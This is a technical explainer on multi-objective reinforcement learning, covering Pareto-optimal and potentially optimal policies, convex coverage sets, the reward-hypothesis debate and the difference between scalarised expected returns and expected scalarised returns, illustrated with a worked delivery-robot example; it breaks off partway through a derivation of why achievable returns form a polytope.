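# Multi-objective reinforcement learning with sets of policies: adapting to preferences and to worst-case rewards

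## Choosing how to act before the reward is settled

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems with more than one measure of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or the software that runs a dam, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward. The designer has to fix the formula for that reward before training begins. In the multi-objective version, the agent receives a separate reward for each measure, and the designer may leave open how much each one counts. Training can then produce a set of different ways to behave, and someone chooses from the set when the priorities are clear.

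A related body of research assumes that there is one true reward, but that the designers know only a range of candidates for it. They too may prepare several policies and choose among them late. The two literatures developed largely separately and use conflicting terms, but they study the same mathematical object under one assumption about the reward.

### States, actions and totals

Both model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the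 present state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. It is deterministic if it fixes one action per state and stochastic if it leaves some choices to chance. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so ten states with four actions each allow just over a million.

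Discounting means that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent, and a steady income of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The discount factor thus sets how much the near future matters relative to the far one, and it keeps the total finite when the process never ends. Since transitions are random, one judges a policy $\pi$ by its expected total:

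$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right].$$

With a single reward, a policy's value is one number, so any two policies can be compared. By a classical theorem, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless.

When the reward has $n$ components, one per objective, applying the same formula to each component gives a list of $n$ expected totals, the policy's return vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi$. Neither of two policies may be better on every objective, since one may be faster and the other cheaper. A weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ makes them comparable because it specifies how much each objective counts. Its entries are usually non-negative and sum to 1, and the policy's value for that preference is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$. Sometimes the weights are prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*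 (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a mine, where the return vector lists the expected kilos of each mineral, the weights are the day's prices per kilo (rescaled to sum to 1), and the weighted sum is the worth of everything dug up.

### Why the reward may be open

One common reason to train before settling the weights is that they may change or arrive late. Roijers and colleagues also give the example of a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost hours, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market. But the price of credits fluctuates, and replanning a complex network every morning may take too much computing. The operator can instead compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, then look up the right one each day.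 People's preferences can change too. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who may balance time, cost and comfort differently than usual on the day of an important meeting.

In other cases the preference may be stable, but nobody has managed to write it down. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give two reasons why this is hard. People struggle to turn "good" and "bad" into the exact numbers that a reward function needs for every state and action. They also tend to confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can seem good merely because good states are easy to reach from it. People can often supply a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that remain possible. An expert may give upper and lower bounds, a user may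 answer yes-or-no questions ("is this worth at least $b$?"), or the designer may rule out rewards that don't fit the user's past behavior. Each piece of information typically becomes a linear inequality, and together the inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat faces, that contains the true reward.

If the agent must act without learning the true reward, a single policy has to serve for every candidate reward. The designer must then decide how to hedge, for example by maximizing the worst-case value or by limiting regret, the value lost compared with the best policy for the true reward. If the agent learns the reward before acting, it can choose from several policies prepared in advance. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies this second case, where the agent sees the reward only at test time, after it has learned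 its policies.

Designers prepare policies before the reward is known partly because computing a new one takes time, and partly because a policy may need other preparation before anyone can use it. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a rescue team preparing for several possible layouts of a disaster area. An assessment on site reveals which routes are blocked before the mission starts, but by then it is too late to draw up a new plan, because responders have to train for it and somebody has to approve it. In healthcare, each treatment protocol may need its own clinical validation. Each policy in these settings takes work to prepare, even if a computer can find it in a second, so the designer wants a set that is small as well as good.

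### One form for both problems

Suppose every candidate reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of what happens at each step, $r_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a,s') = \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a,s')$. The features might be metres travelled and battery charge used; the unknown part is $\mathbf{w}$. Sums and expectations both let a constant weight pass through them, so

$$V^\pi_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}_t\right] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t\right].$$

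The expectation on the right does not contain $\mathbf{w}$ and depends only on the policy. Once it is known, computing the policy's value under any candidate reward takes one multiplication per feature and a sum. Transfer-learning researchers call this vector the policy's successor features. It is also the policy's return vector in a multi-objective problem whose objectives are the features. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) make this connection explicit in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*. When feature $i$ is treated as objective $i$, the policies that solve every linear task also solve the multi-objective problem for every weighting, and vice versa, so an algorithm built for either problem works on the other.

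In a small problem, the linearity assumption loses no generality. If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise, then any reward table $r(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of the features. The policy's vector then lists how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair, which is the form Regan and Boutilier use. The drawback is that the vector needs a component for every pair, so 64 states with five actions require 320. In larger problems the designer picks a few features instead, and the assumption becomes restrictive because, as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the chosen features may miss something important about the environment.

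The derivation also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same whichever reward is true. Lutz and colleagues do not make this assumption. Their candidate worlds may differ both in which routes are open and in what the team gains by reaching the end of a route. A policy then has a different expected outcome in each world, so no single vector of feature totals describes it.

Roijers and colleagues trace another way of seeing this connection to work by White and Kim in 1980. If only one of the objectives is the true one and nothing the agent observes reveals which, a weight of 0.3 on speed can mean a 30 percent chance that speed is all that matters, rather than that a customer gives speed 30 percent of the importance. Both interpretations give the same weighted sum, so an agent that maximises expected value chooses the same policy under either.

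### Five policies for a delivery robot

An invented example illustrates the remaining definitions. A delivery robot earns one score for speed and another for energy saving, with higher being better on both, and its engineers can choose from five deterministic policies, A to E. Let $w$ be the weight on speed, so that energy saving has weight $1-w$. Policy A has return vector (14, 1), so it is worth $14w + (1-w) = 1 + 13w$. The same calculation gives the values of the other policies.

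| Policy | Speed | Energy saving | Value at weight $w$ on speed | Best of the five when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | $1 + 13w$ | $w \geq 0.5$ |
| B | 8 | 7 | $7 + w$ | $0.3 \leq w \leq 0.5$ |
| C | 3 | 8 | $8 - 5w$ | never |
| D | 1 | 10 | $10 - 9w$ | $w \leq 0.3$ |
| E | 6 | 5 | $5 + w$ | never |

Policy B is faster than policy E and saves more energy, so no sensible customer would choose E over B. One policy Pareto-dominates another, as B does E, if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ dominates $\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$ when $V^{\pi}_i \geq V^{\pi'}_i$ for all $i$ and $V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i$ for some $i$. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. Among the five, A, B, C and D are Pareto-optimal, because switching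 from any one of them to another improves one score and lowers the other.

No policy in the table dominates policy C, because A, B and E save less energy and D is slower. Yet no weight makes C the best choice. C is worth more than B only when $8 - 5w > 7 + w$, which means $w$ is below one sixth, and worth more than D only when $8 - 5w > 10 - 9w$, which means $w$ is above one half. C comes closest to being the best at $w = 0.3$, where it is worth 6.5 while B and D are both worth 7.3.

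Call a policy potentially optimal if it is best for at least one reward in the set considered possible. With every $w$ from 0 to 1 possible, A, B and D qualify and C does not. The three of them also form a convex coverage set, that is, a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weight vector:

$$\forall \mathbf{w}\ \exists \pi \in \mathrm{CCS}\ \forall \pi' : \ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}.$$

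If all of an engineer's customers judge policies by weighted sums, the engineer can delete C and E without making any customer worse off, but deleting any of the other three would make some customer worse off. Without B, for instance, a customer with $w = 0.4$ would get 6.4 from D instead of 7.4 from B.

### Two senses of "nondominated"

Many authors call the Pareto-optimal policies "nondominated", but the literature on uncertain rewards uses the word differently. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some reward in the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$. Its illustration also has five policies, one of which is labelled "dominated" because, like policy C, it is not optimal for any reward. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) follows the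 same usage. Alegre and colleagues use the word both ways within a few lines, first for the Pareto front and then for the convex coverage set, though they do say that the second use compares weighted sums. A reader told that an algorithm "finds all nondominated policies" therefore has to check whether that includes policies like C. The terms "Pareto-optimal" and "potentially optimal" avoid this ambiguity.

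In the robot example, the potentially optimal policies are a subset of the Pareto-optimal ones, but only because the weights there cannot be negative. Zahavy and colleagues allow every direction of $\mathbf{w}$, including those with negative entries, which makes sense when the designer does not know whether a feature is good or bad. Suppose a reward with weights −2 and −3 on the robot's two scores were possible. Policy E, which looked useless to everybody when the weights could not be negative, would then be the best at −27, ahead of C at −30, A at −31, D at −32 and B at −37.

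Alegre and colleagues consider only non-negative weights that sum to 1, and say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward never changes which policy is best. Rescaling justifies fixing the sum, but not assuming that the weights are non-negative. Adding the negative of each feature whose weight might be negative as a further objective lets every candidate reward have non-negative weights again. But a policy that gains on a feature then loses the same amount on its negative, so no policy can dominate another with a different return vector. Pareto dominance therefore becomes useless as a filter, and deciding which policies to keep depends on which rewards are possible.

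### What a coin toss changes

The engineers have even less reason to keep C if they can choose between policies at random. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each shift and follows B for the whole shift on heads and D on tails, its expected return vector is the average of (8, 7) and (1, 10), which is (4.5, 8.5). This is better than C's (3, 8) on both scores. Any probability of choosing B between 2/7 and 2/3 gives a mixture that dominates C.

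This is also why C is never best for a weighted sum. If the mixture has a higher value than C at some weight, at least one of the two policies in it must too, because an average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) uses this observation to define the set of policies that no weighted mixture of others dominates.

C is on the Pareto front only because the agent may not randomise. Allowing it to do so removes gaps of this kind. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return vectors of all memoryless stochastic policies form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two achievable vectors is also achievable. Researchers had long described the set as irregular in shape, although the result follows from older work on constrained decision processes. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024),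 in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, add that in a finite problem the set is a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners, provided that the process can start in any state. The front has a similar structure when agents are judged by their long-run average cost instead of a discounted total. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, in this setting, a policy that randomises in at most one state can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners of the front.

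For the robot with randomisation, the Pareto front is a bent line from A to B and on to D. Only neighbours on that line are worth mixing, because a fair coin toss between A and D yields (7.5, 5.5), which B dominates. The front now has infinitely many points, but A, B and D are still enough for every customer who weighs the objectives in a weighted sum. A coin toss between B and D is also potentially optimal, since it ties with both at 7.3 when $w = 0.3$, but at every weight B or D alone does at least as well. Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish the full set of potentially optimal policies, which is typically infinite once randomisation is allowed, from a convex coverage set, which can stay finite and whose policies can be mixed to produce the entire front.

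Memory can provide some of the same benefit as randomizing. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White in which a process has a single state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing the third action returns (10, 10), and no other memoryless deterministic policy dominates it. Alternating between the first two actions returns about (15.8, 14.2) without any randomness, and requires remembering only the last action. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on which policies it is compared with.

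C is still useful when each shift matters and not only the average. Tossing a fair coin between B and D gives a good average, but each shift has either B's energy saving of 7 or D's speed of 1. If a customer insists on an expected speed of at least 2 and energy saving of at least 8 from the policy in use on each shift, C is the only one of the five policies that qualifies. The case against chance is stronger in medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice between drugs. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) also gives interpretability and safety as reasons to insist on deterministic treatment protocols. Where such reasons hold and the preference may not be a weighted sum, the designer has to keep the whole deterministic Pareto front, including C.

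## When one weighted reward is enough and when it is not

A customer who knows exactly how much speed and energy saving matter needs only one of the delivery robot's policies, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find it. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the engineers combine the two scores at each step into the single reward $0.4\,r_{\text{speed}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{energy}}$ and train on that. The total of the weighted rewards equals the weighted sum of the totals, so the best policy for the new reward also has the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$. Here that is policy B, at 7.4. Roijers and colleagues agree that several objectives pose no difficulty in this case, but add that in large problems the separate totals can be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

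### The case for a single number

The conversion is valuable because most standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s') \mid s, a\right].$$

The best value obtainable from a state, $V^*$, is the reward for the next step plus the discounted best value from wherever that step leads. An agent with good estimates of $V^*$ can therefore choose well by looking one step ahead and ignoring how it reached its current state. Training also takes only one run, and nobody has to choose from a set of policies afterwards.

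Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Roijers and colleagues point out that this "reward hypothesis" implies that a problem with several objectives can always be turned into one with a single additive reward.

Utility theory gives a reason to believe something like this. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that can rank any two lotteries and whose rankings contain no cycles. They also assumed continuity and independence. Continuity means that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset. Independence means that replacing a prize in a lottery with one the agent likes equally leaves the lottery equally good, while replacing it with a better one improves the lottery.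 They proved that such an agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the expected number. An agent that breaks these rules can lose money. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started.

The theorem assigns one number to a complete outcome, such as a whole shift of deliveries. Sutton's hypothesis also needs that number to be a sum of rewards received at each step, which takes further assumptions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) builds on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and lists all the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights two kinds of goal that these requirements exclude. In the first, a person can neither rank two options nor call them equally good. In the second, a person holds that no amount of one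 good makes up for a loss of another.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action may be unable to express even a coherent goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no such reward exists for some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has one and construct it if so. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. In each class, they find that a single reward of this kind cannot express most tasks. But whether a suitable reward exists can depend on how the designer defines the state. For example, no reward on a one-state problem can make strict alternation between two actions the only optimal behavior, but one can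 if the state records the last action.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The hypothesis became publicly disputed when Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They hold that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and argue that solving the general problem also covers the special cases, whereas specialised solutions do not usually generalise. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. In a rich enough world, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

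Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reverse the argument about generality in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles single rewards, whereas collapsing a vector into a number loses information. This is correct, but a vector alone does not determine which action to take. Roijers and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *Scalar reward is not enough*, assume that somebody collapses a policy's return vector into one utility before the policy runs, perhaps without noticing. Both sides can therefore accept that the final choice depends on a single number. They disagree about whether a designer can specify that number before training, as a reward for each step.

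Vamplew and colleagues also argue that some preferences cannot be represented by a single number. Their example is a lexicographic preference, which ranks outcomes by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. They are right about the complete ranking when the objectives vary continuously, but this matters less for choosing a policy. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a weighted sum with a small enough weight on the second objective picks a policy that is also best under the lexicographic rule. However, the designer has to know how small that weight must be.

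A similar answer applies to their evidence from biology. They report that a region at the front of the human brain seems to represent something like a common currency of value, but that the exchange rate changes, so food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also criticizes the reward hypothesis but does not accept that having many drives defeats it. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and hunger can be part of the state on which the reward depends. The paper argues that the real obstacle is drives that act as minimum requirements, and it cites a 2022 proof by Miura that multi-dimensional rewards can express strictly more than one-dimensional ones.

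A single reward is harder to defend when goals change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on one tuned mixture of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the engineers must redefine the reward and retrain the car, whereas a car with policies for several mixtures can switch immediately. A single reward could handle the change if the fuel price were part of the state, but the designers would then have to train the car under many prices and keep fuel use separate from the other factors to do so, which is most of what the multi-objective approach requires.

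In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for learning, for imitation and for some development of language. They also accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals did through evolution, and that the difficulty of specifying a reward does not count against a theoretical hypothesis. Their remaining objection is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips, and they want people to be able to inspect and revise the trade-offs. Separate objectives make that easier, but a reward vector, like a weighted sum, still omits any objective that nobody listed.

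### Where the conversion breaks down

Roijers and colleagues divide the conversion into two steps. The designer first chooses a function that turns a return vector into a number, then finds an ordinary decision process whose expected total equals that number. They describe three situations in which the conversion fails.

Converting the objectives into a single reward is impossible before training if the weights are known only afterwards, as with the fluctuating price of pollution credits, though it is trivial once they are known. It is infeasible at any stage if nobody can state the weights. For example, a new train line may shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may fall to a committee whose members disagree. An economist could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues object that this makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which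 is much harder than choosing among real alternatives. For this reason, decision analysts usually present the options before they ask about preferences. The conversion can be undesirable even with known weights, because a utility that is not a weighted sum may break the additivity that the Bellman equation depends on.

Hayes and colleagues also criticize how engineers commonly design rewards, which is to guess one, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward until the behavior seems acceptable. Engineers who work this way see only the policies that their guesses produce, and published papers rarely report how much work the failed attempts took. Changes in the weights also don't produce proportional changes in the results. In the robot example, raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, since policy A is best throughout, but moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 raises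 the speed score from 8 to 14. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies than the first.

A single number also makes it hard to see why an agent acted as it did. If a household robot breaks a vase, its value estimates may show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 units lower. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can then tell whether the robot estimated the risk to the dog incorrectly or gave it too much weight.

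Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from what the designer knows about the user's utility, then deciding which kinds of policy are acceptable, and then working out which policies to compute. They call this the utility-based approach, whereas older work habitually assumed that the answer is always the Pareto front. They also add situations in which an agent may question its user during training, preferences may shift while the agent is in use, or a user may review a chosen policy and find that the problem was badly described. For example, a city that treats traffic pollution as one objective might discover high levels around a school and then split the objective in two. The following table adapts the classification that both surveys use.

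| What the designer knows about the utility | One policy needed | Several needed, no randomising | Several needed, randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum | One deterministic, memoryless policy | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| It rises with every objective | A deterministic policy that may need memory, or a mixture of policies | A policy for every point on the Pareto front, including policies with memory | Convex coverage set, whose policies the user can mix |

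Roijers and colleagues observe that only one of these cases requires the whole Pareto front. But the table assumes that users judge a policy by its expected return.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

Let $u$ be a function that turns a return vector into a utility. A user who wants balance might take the smaller of the two scores, $u(x, y) = \min(x, y)$, which is not a weighted sum. Let $\mathbf{G}^\pi$ be the vector of discounted totals from a single run, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) defines as a random variable whose expectation is the policy's value. There are then two ways to score a policy:

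$$u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^\pi]\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G}^\pi)\right].$$

The utility of the expected return is usually called scalarised expected returns (SER), and the expected utility of the return is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). To see the difference, suppose a gamble returns (4, 0) on heads and (0, 4) on tails, while a safe policy always returns (1, 1).

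| Policy | Heads | Tails | Utility of the expected return (SER) | Expected utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | min(2, 2) = 2 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| Safe | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | min(1, 1) = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

With the minimum, SER favours the gamble and ESR favours the safe policy. With a weighted sum and equal weights of 0.5, both criteria give 2 for the gamble and 1 for the safe policy. The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because the expected weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected returns.

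The right criterion depends on how the user experiences the results. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so early and late arrivals can offset each other across days, and the commuter should judge a route by its average. The other is fined for every late arrival, so each journey matters separately and ESR is appropriate. ESR also suits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

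The argument from utility theory supports only ESR. Someone who uses SER with the minimum as the utility function is indifferent between a certain (4, 0) and a certain (0, 4), both worth 0, but values a coin toss between them at 2. This violates the independence axiom. The preference is still reasonable if the policy will run hundreds of times, because the user then cares about the long-run average and not the result of any one toss.

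### Coins, memory and rewards after deployment

Under SER, a nonlinear utility can make it worthwhile to randomise between policies. If a customer of the delivery robot wants the smaller score to be as high as possible, the best of the five policies is B, with scores of (8, 7) and a utility of 7. Using B on 90 percent of shifts and D, with (1, 10), on the rest gives an expected return of (7.3, 7.3), which raises the utility to 7.3. The same calculation applies to a designer who fears the worst possible weights, since those weights put everything on the lower score. Under ESR, if every shift returns exactly the scores in the robot table, the mixture has an expected utility of $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.4$, which is worse than using B alone. An average of expected utilities never exceeds the largest of them, so choosing between policies at random cannot help an ESR user.

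Memory can help such a user. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a further (4, 0) and a further (0, 4). An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), so its expected utility under the minimum is 4. An agent without memory will match its first reward half the time, whatever it does, and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0, so its expected utility is 2.

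The same example shows why the usual algorithms fail. Each reward alone has utility 0, but together they have utility 4, so the utility of the total is not the sum of the utilities of the steps. The value of the next step depends on what the agent has already collected, which the ordinary Bellman equation does not take into account. Under SER, the agent needs no memory if it may toss a coin in the second state, since its expected return is then (4, 4). If the policy must be deterministic, the agent needs memory under SER too.

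The standard remedy is an augmented state, which attaches the running total of discounted rewards,

$$\mathbf{r}^{\text{acc}}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i,$$

to the ordinary state. It partly vindicates Silver and colleagues. If an agent carries its running total, the designer can pay it at each step the amount by which $u$ of the total has just risen. With no further discounting these payments add up to the utility of the whole run, apart from a constant, so a single reward can express the preference after all. The cost is a larger problem. Ten steps that each pay (4, 0) or (0, 4) can produce 11 different undiscounted totals, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ they can produce 1,024.

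In April 2026 Vamplew and Foale pointed out that an agent with an augmented state has to keep observing its rewards after it stops learning, because its policy depends on their running total. The literature had overlooked this requirement. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it is trained, since its policy uses only the environment's state. Observing rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading, but it may be impractical for a robot whose trainers measured success with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers that its future owners won't have. The same problem arises when a robot learns in a simulator and its rewards depend on internal variables that nobody can measure in the physical world.

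The policy does not need the running total, however, if the agent always reaches a given state with the same total, as happens in fully deterministic environments or when all reward comes at the end. For other cases, Vamplew and Foale propose training a model to predict the reward from each transition. Such a model can be exact if the transition determines the reward, but it fails when the reward is random. In their coin example, it would learn the average, (2, 2). An agent relying on it could not tell which reward it had received, so its expected utility would fall from 4 to 2.

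Vamplew and Foale then add an alternative first action that leads to a guaranteed reward of (3, 3). An agent should ignore this option if it will see its true rewards, and otherwise take it for an expected utility of 3. Designers who expect to lose access to the rewards should therefore train the agent on predicted rewards from the start, instead of substituting predictions later. They establish this by argument and small examples, and do not measure how much performance real robots would lose.

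### A test of weighted and unweighted scoring

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how well repeated training with different weights recovers the Pareto front. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and kept a separate estimate for each objective. One version chose the action with the largest weighted sum of estimates. The other used Chebyshev scoring, which measures each estimate's weighted distance from an ideal value and picks the action whose largest distance is smallest. Their third method, Pareto Q-learning, learns many policies in a single run by comparing vectors of estimates directly.

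The first environment was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine loses a point for every step and finds richer treasure farther away. This version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. Shah and Jeewa trained the weighted methods separately on 11 weight vectors, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged all results over ten random seeds. Hypervolume in the table is the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome. The last column gives the distance between the solutions found and the true Pareto front.

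| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume (maximum 801.84) | Distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, with discounted returns of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) for treasure and time. It missed the other solutions because the front bends inwards, not because learning failed. As with policy C, no choice of weights favours them. The two extremes alone reach 97 percent of the maximum hypervolume, so hypervolume is a poor guide to how many options a user has.

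Whether the eight missing solutions matter depends on the criterion. One solution that Chebyshev scoring found returns (1.96, −4.095) for treasure and time. A submarine that picks the deep extreme with probability 0.405 and the shallow one otherwise has the same expected time cost and an expected treasure of about 8.1. Only a user who cares about the result of each dive rather than the average, or who forbids randomising, has reason to prefer the solution in between.

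The Chebyshev result is more troubling, because in theory each Pareto-optimal policy has some Chebyshev weights that favour it. Shah and Jeewa observed that both weighted methods often found solutions during training and later lost them, and they suspect a bias towards certain regions of the front. Another likely cause is that the Chebyshev version applies a nonlinear score only to estimates of future reward and leaves out the reward the agent has already collected.

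In the second environment, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of object in a larger space, and the true front is unknown. With 64 weight vectors and 800,000 steps for each, the ranking reversed, and the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev scoring. It also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in the paper's results table, though the text gives 14 and 11. Most of the 64 training runs therefore added nothing new. Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move to methods that learn many policies in one run, but Pareto Q-learning could not handle an environment as large as Four-Room, so their only direct evidence for that advice comes from the submarine environment. The wasted runs were also partly due to the evenly spaced weights, and an algorithm that chooses each new weight vector based on the policies already found can avoid many of them.

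### Guarantees that need a weighted sum

Algorithms that compute a convex coverage set try corner weights and stop when none yields a better policy. They can safely stop because each policy's value is linear in the weights, so the best value over all policies is a convex surface made of flat pieces. For a user whose utility is nonlinear, the finished set is guaranteed to be enough only under SER, and only if the user accepts mixtures of policies. A preference-conditioned policy trained on weighted sums has the same limit, since at best it learns the policies that are optimal for some weights.

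A policy is also easy to check against uncertain rewards when the rewards are linear in known features. If the possible weights form a polytope, a single policy's lowest value and largest regret both occur at corners, so the designer only has to check the finitely many corners.

Generalized policy improvement guarantees a policy at least as good as every stored one, provided the agent knows the stored policies' action values exactly. The proof uses the Bellman equation, so it requires an additive reward. An ESR user can therefore rely on the guarantee only if the state includes the running total. Successor features have a related limit, because they record only expected totals, not their spread. The gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 4) has the same successor features as a policy that always returns (2, 2), but if utility is the smaller of the two totals, the gamble's expected utility is 0 and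 the other policy's is 2. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had defined a coverage set for ESR. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* proposed such sets a year later, by comparing whole distributions of returns instead of their averages.

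## Computing every policy that some preference could favour

If a designer can compute a convex coverage set, nobody has to guess the weights in advance. The designer lists what each policy achieves, and the user chooses from the list. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that a whole set takes more computing than a single policy, but the designer computes it only once and can do so ahead of time, when more computing power is available.

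Li and colleagues point out that choosing from a list also avoids problems caused by how objectives are scaled. If one objective has much larger numbers than the others, it can dominate the choice even when its weight is small. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers multiplied every speed score by 100. A customer who put a weight of 0.1 on speed would get policy D under the old scores and policy A under the new ones, even though their preferences hadn't changed. Someone who compared the outcomes directly would notice that the policy was different.

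The plan works only if a finite set of policies is enough and the algorithm can detect when the set is complete. Both conditions hold, for geometric reasons, in a finite problem with known transition probabilities and rewards.

### Why the achievable returns form a polytope

Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. For every state $s'$ these numbers have to balance:

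$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

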